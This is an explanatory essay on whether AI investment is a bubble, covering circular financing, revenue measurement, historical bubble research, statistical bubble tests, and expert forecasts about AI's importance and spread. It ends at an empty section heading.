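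The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined 14 such deals in its October 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report*. Investors provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments, according to *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026). Even if all $950 billion went towards those commitments, another $450 billion would have to come from elsewhere. Stan (2026) reports in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* that a handful of companies hold most of the financing and commitments.

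The IMF calls the danger "wrong-way risk", meaning that several losses tend to happen together. If an AI developer runs into trouble, its suppliers can expect less revenue, their shares in the developer fall in value, and the debt connected with the deal becomes less likely to be repaid. A supplier that lost an ordinary customer would lose only the revenue.

Borrowing has made this more serious. The largest data-centre companies now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider fairly safe), up from less than 1% in 2024. Their spare cash is shrinking as they build. Some smaller companies that rent out AI computing power have more debt and lower profits, so they are more likely to fail first. In April 2026 the IMF considered the effect of circular financing on financial stability modest, but by October it had named a fall in AI-related share and debt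 prices as one of three main risks to financial markets.

The IMF's findings describe what would happen if AI companies disappointed investors, but do not show that they will. The most useful figure for judging demand would be revenue from customers that no AI supplier has financed, because it would more fairly measure how much people outside the industry want to buy AI. Bernstein and Cummings note that leaving out circular revenue would make the remaining revenue target even harder to meet.

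### Why reported revenue can mislead

Run-rate revenue is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI told investors that it ended September with a run rate of about $50 billion. Multiplying its third-quarter revenue by four gives $40 billion, and its actual revenue for the first nine months of the year was about $22 billion. All three figures can be accurate for a company that is growing quickly.

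A run rate doesn't account for customers leaving. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The State of AI, 2026* (2026) points out that a large client that buys through an AI company's programming interface can easily leave, since it usually has no subscription to cancel. If a client that spends $500 million a month leaves, the annual run rate falls by $6 billion. This matters particularly for Anthropic, because large customers provide most of its revenue and account for much of its high net revenue retention.

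Anthropic's run rate has so far forecast its revenue reasonably well. Peck reports that the run rate passed $65 billion in the second quarter, when revenue was equivalent to $46 billion a year. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. A run rate can be too low during rapid growth, but it would be far too high at the start of a decline, when investors would most need an accurate figure.

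Accounting rules also make companies' revenues hard to compare. In September, news outlets reported OpenAI's annualized revenue as about $70 billion, and in October the figure dropped to $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that OpenAI's sales had not fallen. When a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can count the full $100 as revenue and the provider's share as a cost, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to count OpenAI's revenue the way Anthropic does.

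Both methods follow accepted accounting rules, but comparing Anthropic's $17 billion with OpenAI's $10 billion exaggerates Anthropic's lead. Adding an AI developer's revenue to a cloud provider's can also count the same customer's payment twice, which would overstate the industry's ability to cover its spending.

Another concern is that some customers may be paying with investors' money. The Algorithmic Bridge argues, without giving figures, that a large part of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue comes from other AI companies, which might fail together if AI disappointed. A start-up that buys AI from Anthropic and sells it to the public at a loss is using investors' money to pay Anthropic, much as eToys used investors' money to deliver toys. Outsiders can't tell how common this is, but a list of large customers by industry would help.

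### Price cuts

Prices for AI are falling, partly because of competition. According to Nolan, Anthropic reported that lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Its revenue still rose by more than $5 billion, so price cuts removed about a tenth of the growth it would otherwise have had. OpenAI cut prices aggressively, and its revenue rose almost 50% in the quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). New models and AI agents also helped, so it is hard to know how much of the increase came from lower prices.

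Falling prices encourage lasting use because more people can afford the technology, but they also make it harder for investors to recover their money. In the five-year example, half of each dollar of revenue was left after running costs. If prices fall by 20% and running costs stay the same, a service that sold for $1.00 sells for 80 cents and still costs 50 cents to run, which leaves 30 cents. Customers would have to use two-thirds more of the service for investors to recover the same investment, and required revenue would rise from $369 billion to $492 billion.

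Cheaper computing can offset this. If running costs also fell by 20%, half of revenue would still be left after paying them, and customers would need to use only a quarter more. AI companies have been reducing their costs, but customers' ability to switch to models with freely downloadable weights limits how much of the savings the companies can keep. Bernstein and Cummings report that the telecoms company AT&T is increasingly making this switch.

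### What would remain after a crash

Hardly any AI revenue depends on buyers hoping to resell what they bought, but subsidies make demand hard to measure, since OpenAI spends more than $2 for each dollar it collects. Some of that spending goes to developing new models, which a company could cut back while still serving its existing customers.

AI equipment left over from a crash would not last as long as the railways or the telecoms networks did. A company that bought unused fibre in 2002 could wait several years for traffic to grow. A company that bought cheap AI chips after a crash would need to replace them within a few years, and would have to charge enough to pay for the replacements. The buildings and power connections would last longer, and so would the trained models, which cost little to store but still need chips to run.

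Prices could therefore fall sharply after a crash and later rise again. Whether people kept using AI would depend on how many would pay a price that covered new chips as well as electricity. OpenAI and Anthropic could provide some evidence now by publishing the cost of serving existing customers, including replacing worn-out chips, separately from the cost of developing the next model.

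## Share prices and investor behaviour

Investors price shares by estimating a company's future profits, so people often read a boom as a sign that a technology has promise and a crash as proof that it has failed. But a company's profits can fall short of expectations while use of its technology grows. In October 2026, Google lost about half a trillion dollars of market value in a day after search advertising grew more slowly than investors had expected. Landymore (2026), in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*, attributes the slower growth to Google's AI search features, which are hard to make money from and draw users away from its traditional adverts.

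Share prices are still useful evidence if we know what usually causes booms and crashes. The best place to start is technologies that could have had a bubble but didn't.

### Fifty-eight innovations

Goldfarb and Kirsch wanted to compare technologies that had bubbles with ones that did not, using a list drawn up without regard to share prices. They took the list from research on "long waves", slow rises and falls in economic activity that some economists trace to major innovations. Their 58 cases date from 1850 to 1970 and include the telephone, insulin, nylon stockings and the jet engine. For each one, they used old newspapers and business histories to study how people at the time expected to make money from it, then looked for a boom and bust in share prices.

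The telephone was hard to classify as a bubble or not. In mid-1879 investors would pay only $50 for shares in Alexander Graham Bell's company with a face value of $100. Then the telegraph company Western Union agreed to stay out of the telephone business, and within months the last batch of shares sold for $600. Goldfarb and Kirsch reconstructed later prices from Boston newspapers and found that telephone shares doubled from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, then halved by the summer of 1884. But few ordinary people could have taken part in the early stages. Twelve investors owned 56% of the company in 1879, and even the smaller shareholders had an average of more than $1,100 invested, about three years' pay for a typical worker.

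In the end Goldfarb and Kirsch found some speculation in telephone shares, more in radio, and none around insulin, although insulin transformed the treatment of sick children. They identified four conditions that make a bubble more likely:

- Uncertainty about who will profit. In the early 1920s nobody knew whether the money in radio would come from broadcasting, from selling sets or from making equipment, so investors could bet on all three. Once the Supreme Court had upheld Bell's patents, there was much less to bet on in telephones.
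- Specialized companies whose shares the public can buy, which Goldfarb and Kirsch call "pure plays". Someone excited about electric cars would rather own Tesla than General Motors, which makes many other things.
- A persuasive story, which a public event can spread. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic, 127 aviation companies sold shares to the public. Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic, offered less to tell stories about.
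- Inexperienced investors. In the dot-com boom, customers of the online broker E*Trade were more than seven times as likely to trade with borrowed money as customers of the traditional broker Merrill Lynch.

### Electric light in Cleveland and London

Goldfarb and Kirsch illustrate the conditions with a technology that had a bubble in one city but not in another. In April 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve arc lamps, which make light by passing a current across a gap. Cleveland had the story, because newspapers reported the lighting with amazement, and the uncertainty, because nobody knew how best to charge for electric light before there were electricity meters.

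It was hard for the public to buy shares. Brush raised money from wealthy local businessmen who knew him or his backers and mostly kept their shares. Hardly any shares in related companies changed hands. About forty dubious lighting ventures also tried to raise money in the city, apparently with little success.

The Anglo-American Brush Company set up in London in 1882 to sell the same system. It gave exclusive territories to regional companies, the "little Brushes". British electrical companies attracted about £7 million of investment in the first five months of that year. The Brush company's shares lost £600,000 in value over three days in mid-May.

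Goldfarb and Kirsch attribute the difference largely to the stock exchanges. London listed small companies, charged low commissions and settled trades only once a fortnight, so people could buy shares they couldn't afford and hope to sell them before payment was due. New York settled trades the next day and kept small companies out. The cities also differed in other ways, including the monopoly rights that British lighting companies received, and they warn against relying on one example. But the lamps were the same in both cities, so how well they worked can't explain the bubble.

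The crash delayed the use of the technology. Gas companies helped persuade a disillusioned Parliament to pass a restrictive law, and London still lacked electric lighting well into the 1890s, when Paris and New York already had it. This fits poorly with Morck's argument that manias can benefit society by paying for innovation, since London had the mania and still got electric lighting later.

### The score from 0 to 8

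Goldfarb and Kirsch combined the four conditions into a score from 0 to 8, where 8 is the highest risk of a bubble. Their book discusses technologies that should have had bubbles under the framework but did not. They then applied the framework, unchanged, to 30 later technologies, including the internet, liquid crystal displays and keyhole surgery.

*New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2019), a press release from the university where Goldfarb and Kirsch teach, says the four conditions helped to separate speculation from reasonable risk-taking "in every instance". It gives no hit rate, and the claim is stronger than anything the two say in their introduction, where they describe the conditions as neither necessary nor sufficient.

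Testing the framework on new cases was right, but there are two reasons to be cautious about the results. First, anyone scoring the internet in 2019 knew about the dot-com crash, and it is hard to judge how persuasive a story was without being influenced by the outcome. Second, two of the four conditions, novices and a popular story, are also part of Goldfarb and Kirsch's definition of a bubble, so the score is bound to predict bubbles to some extent. A fairer test would measure how well the score predicts large rises and falls in price, regardless of who was buying.

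A more basic limit of the score is that the sample cannot show whether technologies that fail score higher or lower than those that last. All 58 innovations were listed because economic historians already considered them important, so few or none were outright failures. Technologies have become indispensable both with a bubble, as radio did, and without one, as insulin and the laser did.

Goldfarb has given AI an 8, which is a serious warning to shareholders. Aviation and broadcast radio also met all four conditions in the 1920s, and their shares collapsed after 1929, but people went on flying and listening to the radio. NFTs would presumably score close to 8 too, since the public could buy them directly and the buyers included many novices with a story to believe in. Since radio and NFTs would probably score about the same, AI's score should hardly change anyone's estimate of how many people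 will use it in ten years.

One of the conditions, that investors can buy shares in companies focused on the technology, has become easier to meet since Goldfarb gave the score. At that time, investors could already buy shares in Nvidia, which now gets about 92% of its revenue from data centres, but Anthropic was still private. SpaceX, which now also presents itself as an AI company, went public in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's shares began trading that November, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion.

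### Booms without foolish investors

Share prices can also boom and crash when every investor behaves sensibly. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) presents a model in which nobody knows how productive a new technology is, and investors learn about it over time.

A standard formula for valuing a share helps to show how this works:

price = next year's payout ÷ (required return − expected growth)

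The required return is the return investors demand for taking on risk. If a company will pay out $4 a share next year, investors require 8%, and they expect payouts to grow by 4% a year, the share is worth $4 ÷ (0.08 − 0.04), or $100.

1. At first only a few small companies use the technology. If it fails, most people lose little, so the risk is easy to spread and the required return stays at 8%.
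2. Early results are good, and investors now expect growth of 6%. The price rises to 4 ÷ 0.02, or $200.
3. Because the results are good, the whole economy starts to adopt the technology. A failure would now hurt nearly everyone at once, and investors cannot escape that risk by owning other shares. They require 10%, and the price falls back to 4 ÷ 0.04, or $100.

The price doubled and then halved, even though the technology turned out better than people first expected and nobody made a mistake. The numbers in this example are invented, and the actual model is much more elaborate. Pástor and Veronesi argue that such "bubbles" are visible afterwards but impossible to predict, because investors at the second step do not know whether the economy will adopt the technology. They found support for the model in American railways from 1830 to 1861 and the internet from 1992 to 2005.

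Uncertainty about growth can also raise a share's price by itself, as the two economists argued in earlier work on the Nasdaq. If growth in the example is equally likely to be 2% or 6%, the share is worth either $67 or $200, an average of $133. That is a third more than the $100 it would be worth if investors knew growth would be 4%, and the extra value disappears once the uncertainty is gone.

A price crash alone is an unreliable sign that a technology has succeeded. If this model is right, a crash can be such a sign, because it comes when a technology spreads through the economy. But NFT prices also crashed, and NFTs were never widely adopted.

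There is some direct evidence that investors overpay in booms. Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2021), in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, used more than a million patents to study how share prices respond when a company invents something. During bubbles, the inventor's share price rises by more than later results justify, and the 2022 version of the paper estimates the excess at 40%. Competitors' share prices hardly fall, even though their profits suffer.

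Haddad and colleagues explain this by investors' disagreement about which company will win. Suppose ten companies are competing for a market that will be worth $100 billion to a single winner. If each has a one in ten chance, each is worth $10 billion. But if the buyers of each company's shares believe its chance is one in five, each company will sell for $20 billion, and the ten together will sell for twice what the market will be worth. Investors as a group could therefore lose half their money even if they were right about the technology.

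### How often steep rises end in a crash

The economist Eugene Fama has long doubted that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts. Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You tested this by looking at what happened to American industries after their share prices rose steeply. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% within two years.

When an industry had beaten the market by 50 percentage points over the previous two years, its chance of a crash was 19%. At 100 points, the chance was 54%. A steep rise is therefore a warning of a crash, but average returns after steep rises were not unusually low, so Fama was partly right. Both findings can hold because industries that escape a crash can do very well. If, hypothetically, the 54% that crashed lost half their value and the other 46% gained 65%, the average return would still be about 3%.

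Selling early can be costly too. Health shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, a rise that would have looked dangerous by this measure. They then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years and did not fall significantly until 1981.

These odds are hard to apply to AI. The Nasdaq Composite almost doubled between October 2022 and early 2025, but much of the rest of the market rose as well, so the index fell far short of beating the market by 100 points. This is partly because seven big technology companies provided most of the gains in the broader S&P 500 in 2023 and 2024. When an industry makes up a large part of the market, comparing it with the market hides some of its rise. Individual AI companies such as Nvidia rose far more steeply, but the odds come from whole industries and may not hold for single companies.

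### Adjusting prices for technology

Central banks and academics often look for bubbles with a statistical test known as PSY, after its inventors Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu. It checks whether prices are "explosive", meaning that the higher they get, the faster they rise:

change in price = a + b × previous price + random noise

The calculation uses the logarithm of the price, so changes are roughly percentages. b is about zero or negative in an ordinary market and positive in an explosive one. The test repeats the calculation over many periods, takes the strongest result, and compares it with what random price movements would produce.

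Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, point out that a useful technology can also make prices explosive, because investors expect profits to grow faster as it spreads. They simulated markets with a new technology and no speculation. The bubble test should have given a false alarm in 5% of these markets, but it gave one in 93% when they used share prices and in all of them when they used the ratio of prices to dividends.

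Their remedy is to estimate how much of a rise technology can explain, and to test only the rest.

1. Choose a period that was presumably free of bubbles. They used 1975–1990 for the dot-com boom and 2006–2019 for AI.
2. Measure how the Nasdaq moved in that period with three indicators: investment in information technology, productivity, and the number of patents granted.
3. Use that relationship to predict the index in later years from the same indicators.
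4. Subtract the prediction from the actual index, and apply the PSY test to the gap.

A result above the 10% threshold is weak evidence of explosive prices, and one above the 5% threshold is stronger.

| Data tested | Result | 10% threshold | 5% threshold | Explosive periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–2005, unadjusted | 2.20 | 1.92 | 2.18 | May 1996; November 1999 to March 2000 |
| 1975–2005, adjusted | 1.95 | 1.92 | 2.18 | December 1999 to March 2000 |
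| 1975–2025, unadjusted | 2.20 | 2.00 | 2.24 | November 1999 to March 2000 |
| 2006–2025, adjusted | −0.28 | 1.81 | 2.05 | None |

On this evidence, improving technology explains much of the dot-com boom, and speculation dominated only in the last few months. However, the adjusted result barely passes the weaker threshold, and does not pass it if the bubble-free period ends in 1988 or 1992 instead of 1990, or if the indicators are lagged by three months.

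The AI result is steadier. Chen and colleagues tried 121 bubble-free periods and never found explosive prices after 2020, although one version with nine indicators passed the 10% threshold. The ordinary test had also found none in those years, so there was no false alarm to correct for the index as a whole. The adjustment made more difference for single companies. It removed Nvidia's signal, which had been the strongest among the seven big technology companies. Tesla still showed explosive prices, and Apple did so only after the adjustment.

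The main weakness is that a bubble can push up the indicators. Investors' enthusiasm makes it easy for companies to raise money, they spend it on equipment, and the equipment then counts as a sound reason for high prices. If speculation lifted share prices by 40 points and the spending it financed lifted the predicted price by 30, only 10 points would be left to test. Some of the cable that telecoms companies laid in the late 1990s and never used would have counted as technological progress.

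This matters for AI because the prediction depends heavily on investment. In the estimates from 2006–2019, a 10% rise in IT investment raises the predicted index by about 23% if the other indicators stay the same. In the dot-com version, the same rise adds only about 4%. It is therefore unsurprising that the Nasdaq was on average about 17% below its predicted level from 2020 to 2025, during an enormous data-centre boom. The gap could mean that the shares were cheap or that the data centres were a mistake, and the test cannot show which.

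Chen and colleagues acknowledge this. Explosive prices that remain after the adjustment are good evidence of speculation, because the bias makes speculation harder to detect. If none remain, the investment figures may still mask a bubble. Their dot-com finding is therefore less vulnerable to this problem than their AI finding. The AI data also stop in December 2025, so they miss the boom and falls of 2026.

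Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, argue that such tests can detect explosive prices but cannot prove that investors are irrational. They suggest judging each part of the industry separately. They see signs of a bubble in privately owned AI developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects, but much less evidence of one in the big chip and infrastructure companies with large revenues. Judging them separately seems more useful than giving a single verdict on AI, though the chip companies' revenue comes partly from the speculative projects.

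### The falls of late 2026

AI shares have been falling recently. The Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, ended November nearly 14% below its October peak, based on figures in EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026). It was still up about 7% for the year. The fall from the peak is well short of the 40% drop that Greenwood, Shleifer and You would call a crash.

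On 4 December the wider Nasdaq fell another 2.4% and Nvidia lost 7.8%. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) links the fall to reports that OpenAI had missed its revenue target. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below plan and about the same as it had reported for the end of September.

Two months of flat revenue at OpenAI would be a bad sign for investors who are counting on revenue to double every year. AI shares could fall whether people were losing interest in AI, OpenAI had cut its prices, or it had lost customers to Anthropic, but only the loss of interest would be a bad sign for lasting use.

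## The record and present views of experts

Experts know how a technology works, so they may be able to judge whether a fall in share prices comes from a problem with the technology or only from a company's finances. They may also see faults that have not yet put off users. Their opinions deserve more weight the more often experts have been right about earlier technologies.

### The record of technology forecasts

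In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the year 2000. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for an absurd one. He counted forecasts with an average rating of 2 or lower as accurate. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% met this standard. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and widespread business use of computers. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst. Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener had expected 90–95% of the list to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident.

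Other researchers have also evaluated technology forecasts. Wise checked half a century of American predictions in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976). Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues compared forecasting methods in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). Kott and Perconti asked ten senior US Army scientists to judge predictions from the 1990s, including some from a novel, in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018).

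| Study | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions from 1890 to 1940 | Fulfilled, or in the process of being fulfilled | Less than half |
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology events with a predicted year | Happened within 30% of the predicted wait | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
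| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies expected by 2020 | Built and tested, on sale or in use, with partial credit | 76% on average |

Different scoring rules probably explain much of the wide range in results. Fye and colleagues penalized bad timing, so an event predicted for ten years ahead had to happen between seven and thirteen years ahead. Kott and Perconti's judges only had to find that a working system existed somewhere. By that rule, 1990s forecasts of self-balancing electric scooters and tradable digital pictures by 2020 would both have been scored as entirely correct.

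Kott and Perconti chose their rule because the adoption of a weapon depends on wars and budgets as well as on the technology. But the rule makes their high score weak evidence that experts can tell which technologies people will go on using. They also describe the TechCast project, which comes closer to testing that. It predicts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrialized countries, and it reports average errors of one to three years on ten-year forecasts. However, it apparently relies on experts' opinions to decide when a technology has reached 30%.

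Some of the findings are encouraging for people who want to forecast AI. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when. Forecasts about information technology also did better than others. In Albright's study, about 80% of forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti scored forecasts at 87% for technologies that handle information and 65% for those with physical effects.

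Wise found that expertise in the specific field made no difference to accuracy, and that predictions about the effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. An engineer may therefore be fairly good at predicting what AI will be able to do but poor at predicting how it will affect offices or schools.

These hit rates are hard to interpret. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that past forecasters rarely gave probabilities and that researchers usually had no simple method to compare the forecasts with. A forecaster can also score well by making only safe predictions. Luu, who graded the records of well-known futurists, gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mostly for very conservative predictions. Other forecasts are too vague to grade, such as one from 1964 that automation would produce "sophisticated, high-IQ machines"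 by 2000.

Accuracy scores also depend on who grades the forecasts. Hines, a futurist, reports that he and his colleagues were about 67% accurate, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his own predictions. Both figures are well above the score that Albright's outside judges gave Kahn and Wiener, though the forecasts were different. The studies also generally leave out important technologies that the forecasters failed to predict. Kott and Perconti consider such failures as serious as wrong predictions.

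### Why famous mistakes prove little

A few years before the physicist Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor, he called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility". When a colleague asked what he meant, he said 10%. People who distrust experts often cite this forecast as a mistake, but *Failures in technology forecasting*, a blog discussion of several such cases, raises the possibility that it was perfectly reasonable. Someone who gives ten events a 10% chance each should expect one of them to happen, and people will remember the forecast for that one.

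One participant in the discussion replied that even hand-picked cases can set a minimum. If aircraft and nuclear weapons are two of the 100 most important inventions, then at least 2% of such inventions took almost everyone by surprise. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show how often experts were right to dismiss something. Evans notes in *Not even wrong* that people dismissed aircraft, cars and personal computers as toys, but also dismissed plenty of things that never became anything more. A researcher would need to count both kinds of cases to find the likelihood ratio for expert ridicule.

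### Crypto and the early internet

Silicon Republic's *Tech experts seek to burst crypto bubble with scathing letter* (2022) reports that 26 technologists and academics wrote to the leaders of the US Congress in June 2022, urging them to be sceptical of the crypto industry's claims. They called blockchain technology "poorly suited for just about every purpose" that its promoters presented as a public benefit, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Letter Calls Crypto “risky, flawed, and unproven digital financial instruments”*. Diehl, who helped organize the letter, writes in *Congressional Letter Campaign* that he had expected a few hundred signatures and got about 1,700.

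A week later, 21 human rights advocates from 20 countries sent Congress a rebuttal, and the Human Rights Foundation published an account of it. The advocates had relied on bitcoin and stablecoins (cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value), as had tens of millions of others living under authoritarian governments or in unstable economies.

The technologists' scepticism fits what happened to NFTs, but their letter came five months after trading peaked in January, too late to serve as an early warning. Their wider judgement of blockchains is harder to assess. More people were using blockchain applications at the end of 2024 than a year earlier, and someone who needs to move money out of a collapsing currency may have a good use for a blockchain. Even so, the signatories could still be right about nearly all the other uses.

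Several well-informed people were badly wrong about the internet. In a February 1995 Newsweek article, the astronomer Clifford Stoll, who had been online for two decades, ridiculed the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. That December, Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented the Ethernet networking standard, predicted in InfoWorld that the internet would collapse in 1996. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman wrote that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had.

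These mistakes are famous, though, so they are poor evidence of what most specialists thought. Albright's results suggest that specialists could forecast quite well, since cheap worldwide communication was on Kahn and Wiener's list nearly three decades before Stoll's article. Many scientists and engineers also used email daily long before the public could, and that use is better evidence of their opinion than a magazine column.

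Technical experts can misjudge a technology even when they have no money at stake, so agreement among them is not a reliable signal. Stoll and Metcalfe had plenty of technical knowledge and no obvious financial reason to want the internet to fail, but they were wrong about it. The crypto letter seems to support relying on such agreement, but a letter cannot measure agreement because only people who agree with it sign. Nobody knows how many technologists read it and declined. The Block's *Open letter to Congress highlights rift among technologists over blockchains* presents the two letters as evidence of a split.

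The experts' reasons may be more informative than their verdicts. Stoll complained that there was no trustworthy way to send money online, and Metcalfe worried that the network could not cope with its own growth. Engineers later fixed both problems. Critics of blockchain mostly argued that an ordinary database would do the same job more simply, and improving the blockchain may not answer that objection. This distinction is much easier to draw in hindsight, and two episodes are too few to estimate a likelihood ratio. Still, it seems sensible to ask sceptics whether a better version of the technology would answer their objection.

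### Whether AI will matter

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the most useful regular survey of expert opinion on AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at think tanks, so about four-fifths of these experts worked outside industry. The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

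Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 70% chance of reaching at least level 8, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters put the chance at about 66%.

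The panel had answered the same question nine months earlier. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Even the public's average is above the level of credit cards, which would easily count as a lasting technology.

Selection may bias the experts' estimates, since people generally choose to work on AI because they think it is important, and those who agree to answer regular surveys about it may be even more enthusiastic. But superforecasters, who earned their reputation on other subjects, give similar estimates. Nearly 70% of them expect AI's overall effect on the US over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. The experts' enthusiasm for their own field therefore cannot be the whole explanation for their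 estimates.

The exact wording of these questions matters. In one survey, the panel forecast what share of LEAP's own members would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. Someone who is sure that a quarter of the members will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who sees a one in four chance that all of them will. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as ordinary probabilities and revised its report after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

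### How fast it will spread

A technology can spread slowly and still become very important. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* reports that LEAP's experts forecast generative AI would assist 4% of American work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. These figures are much lower than the share of workers who use AI, because someone who uses a chatbot for an hour a week counts as a user but adds only one assisted hour. The forecast still implies that the share of assisted hours will more than quadruple in five years.

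People at AI companies expect much faster change. In August 2026 Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the results. The first and third rows below come from *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), and the second and fourth come from the Korean summary.

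| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 39% yes | 91% yes |
| What share of your working hours could AI do by 2030? (average) | 28% | 75% |
| Will AI be able to do at least 80% of your current work by 2030? | 5% yes | Over 50% yes |
| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the answers (median) | 5.4% | 17.1% |

Sacher and colleagues calculated the growth rates in the last row by putting respondents' answers into Anthropic's economic model. The US economy usually grows by 2–3% a year, so even the public's answers imply exceptionally fast growth. That may be due more to the model than to what the public believes. The questions about work also concern what AI could do, and employers may take years to make full use of it.

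Anthropic's staff have an interest in the company's success, and people who doubted AI would be less likely to work there. But experience with AI probably explains some of the gap. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of US adults said that a task suited to AI takes them a quarter of the usual time or less. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

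The staff may be right about their own jobs but wrong about other people's, because their work suits AI unusually well. A nurse or a builder who expects AI to do a small part of the job may be making an equally good forecast. Anthropic could help settle this by asking both groups for predictions that can be checked within a year.

### Earlier forecasts about AI

Some forecasts about AI can already be checked, and recent ones about its abilities have tended to be too cautious. In August and September 2025, LEAP surveyed its expert panel about the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of very hard mathematical questions, each with a $1 million prize. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof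 of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

If the experts had spread their 60% forecast evenly over the 15 years or so to 2040, they would have given the event only about a 5% chance of happening in the first 14 months, though the fact that it happened does not make the 60% forecast wrong.

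AI also progressed faster at programming than the panel had forecast. METR measures the longest programming tasks, by the time they take humans, that AI models can complete 80% of the time. When the spring 2026 survey began, the longest was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR added a new Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's median forecast of 3 hours and was more than four-fifths of the increase the experts had expected, with over seven months of the year left.

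Specialist knowledge has not given forecasters much of an advantage so far. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. That agrees with Wise's finding about predictions made before the Second World War.

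Murphy and colleagues note that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what AI company leaders have warned of. In an article quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), The Economist suggested that some of the grandest claims may be made partly for marketing. That is a good reason to check such claims, but rejecting them automatically would have been a mistake, because progress in mathematics and programming was faster than the more independent panel expected. However, the superintelligence that some of the leaders described as imminent has not arrived, and someone who correctly predicts a model's abilities may still be wrong about how many people will pay for it.

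### Whether AI shares cost too much

An expert who is right about all of this could still lose money on AI shares, because the price may already reflect expectations of even better results. Computer scientists have no special knowledge of whether shares are overpriced, so it makes more sense to ask investors and people who study bubbles. In Bank of America's October 2025 survey of fund managers, 54% said AI shares were in a bubble and 38% disagreed. Goldfarb gives AI the highest possible score for bubble risk.

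Fund managers have biases of their own. Those who own AI shares have a reason to talk them up, and those who sold too early have a reason to hope for a crash. A manager can also believe that shares are overpriced but keep holding them, because clients will complain if the fund falls behind a rising market. Managers' statements about a bubble may therefore not match how they invest their clients' money.

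### Whether people welcome it

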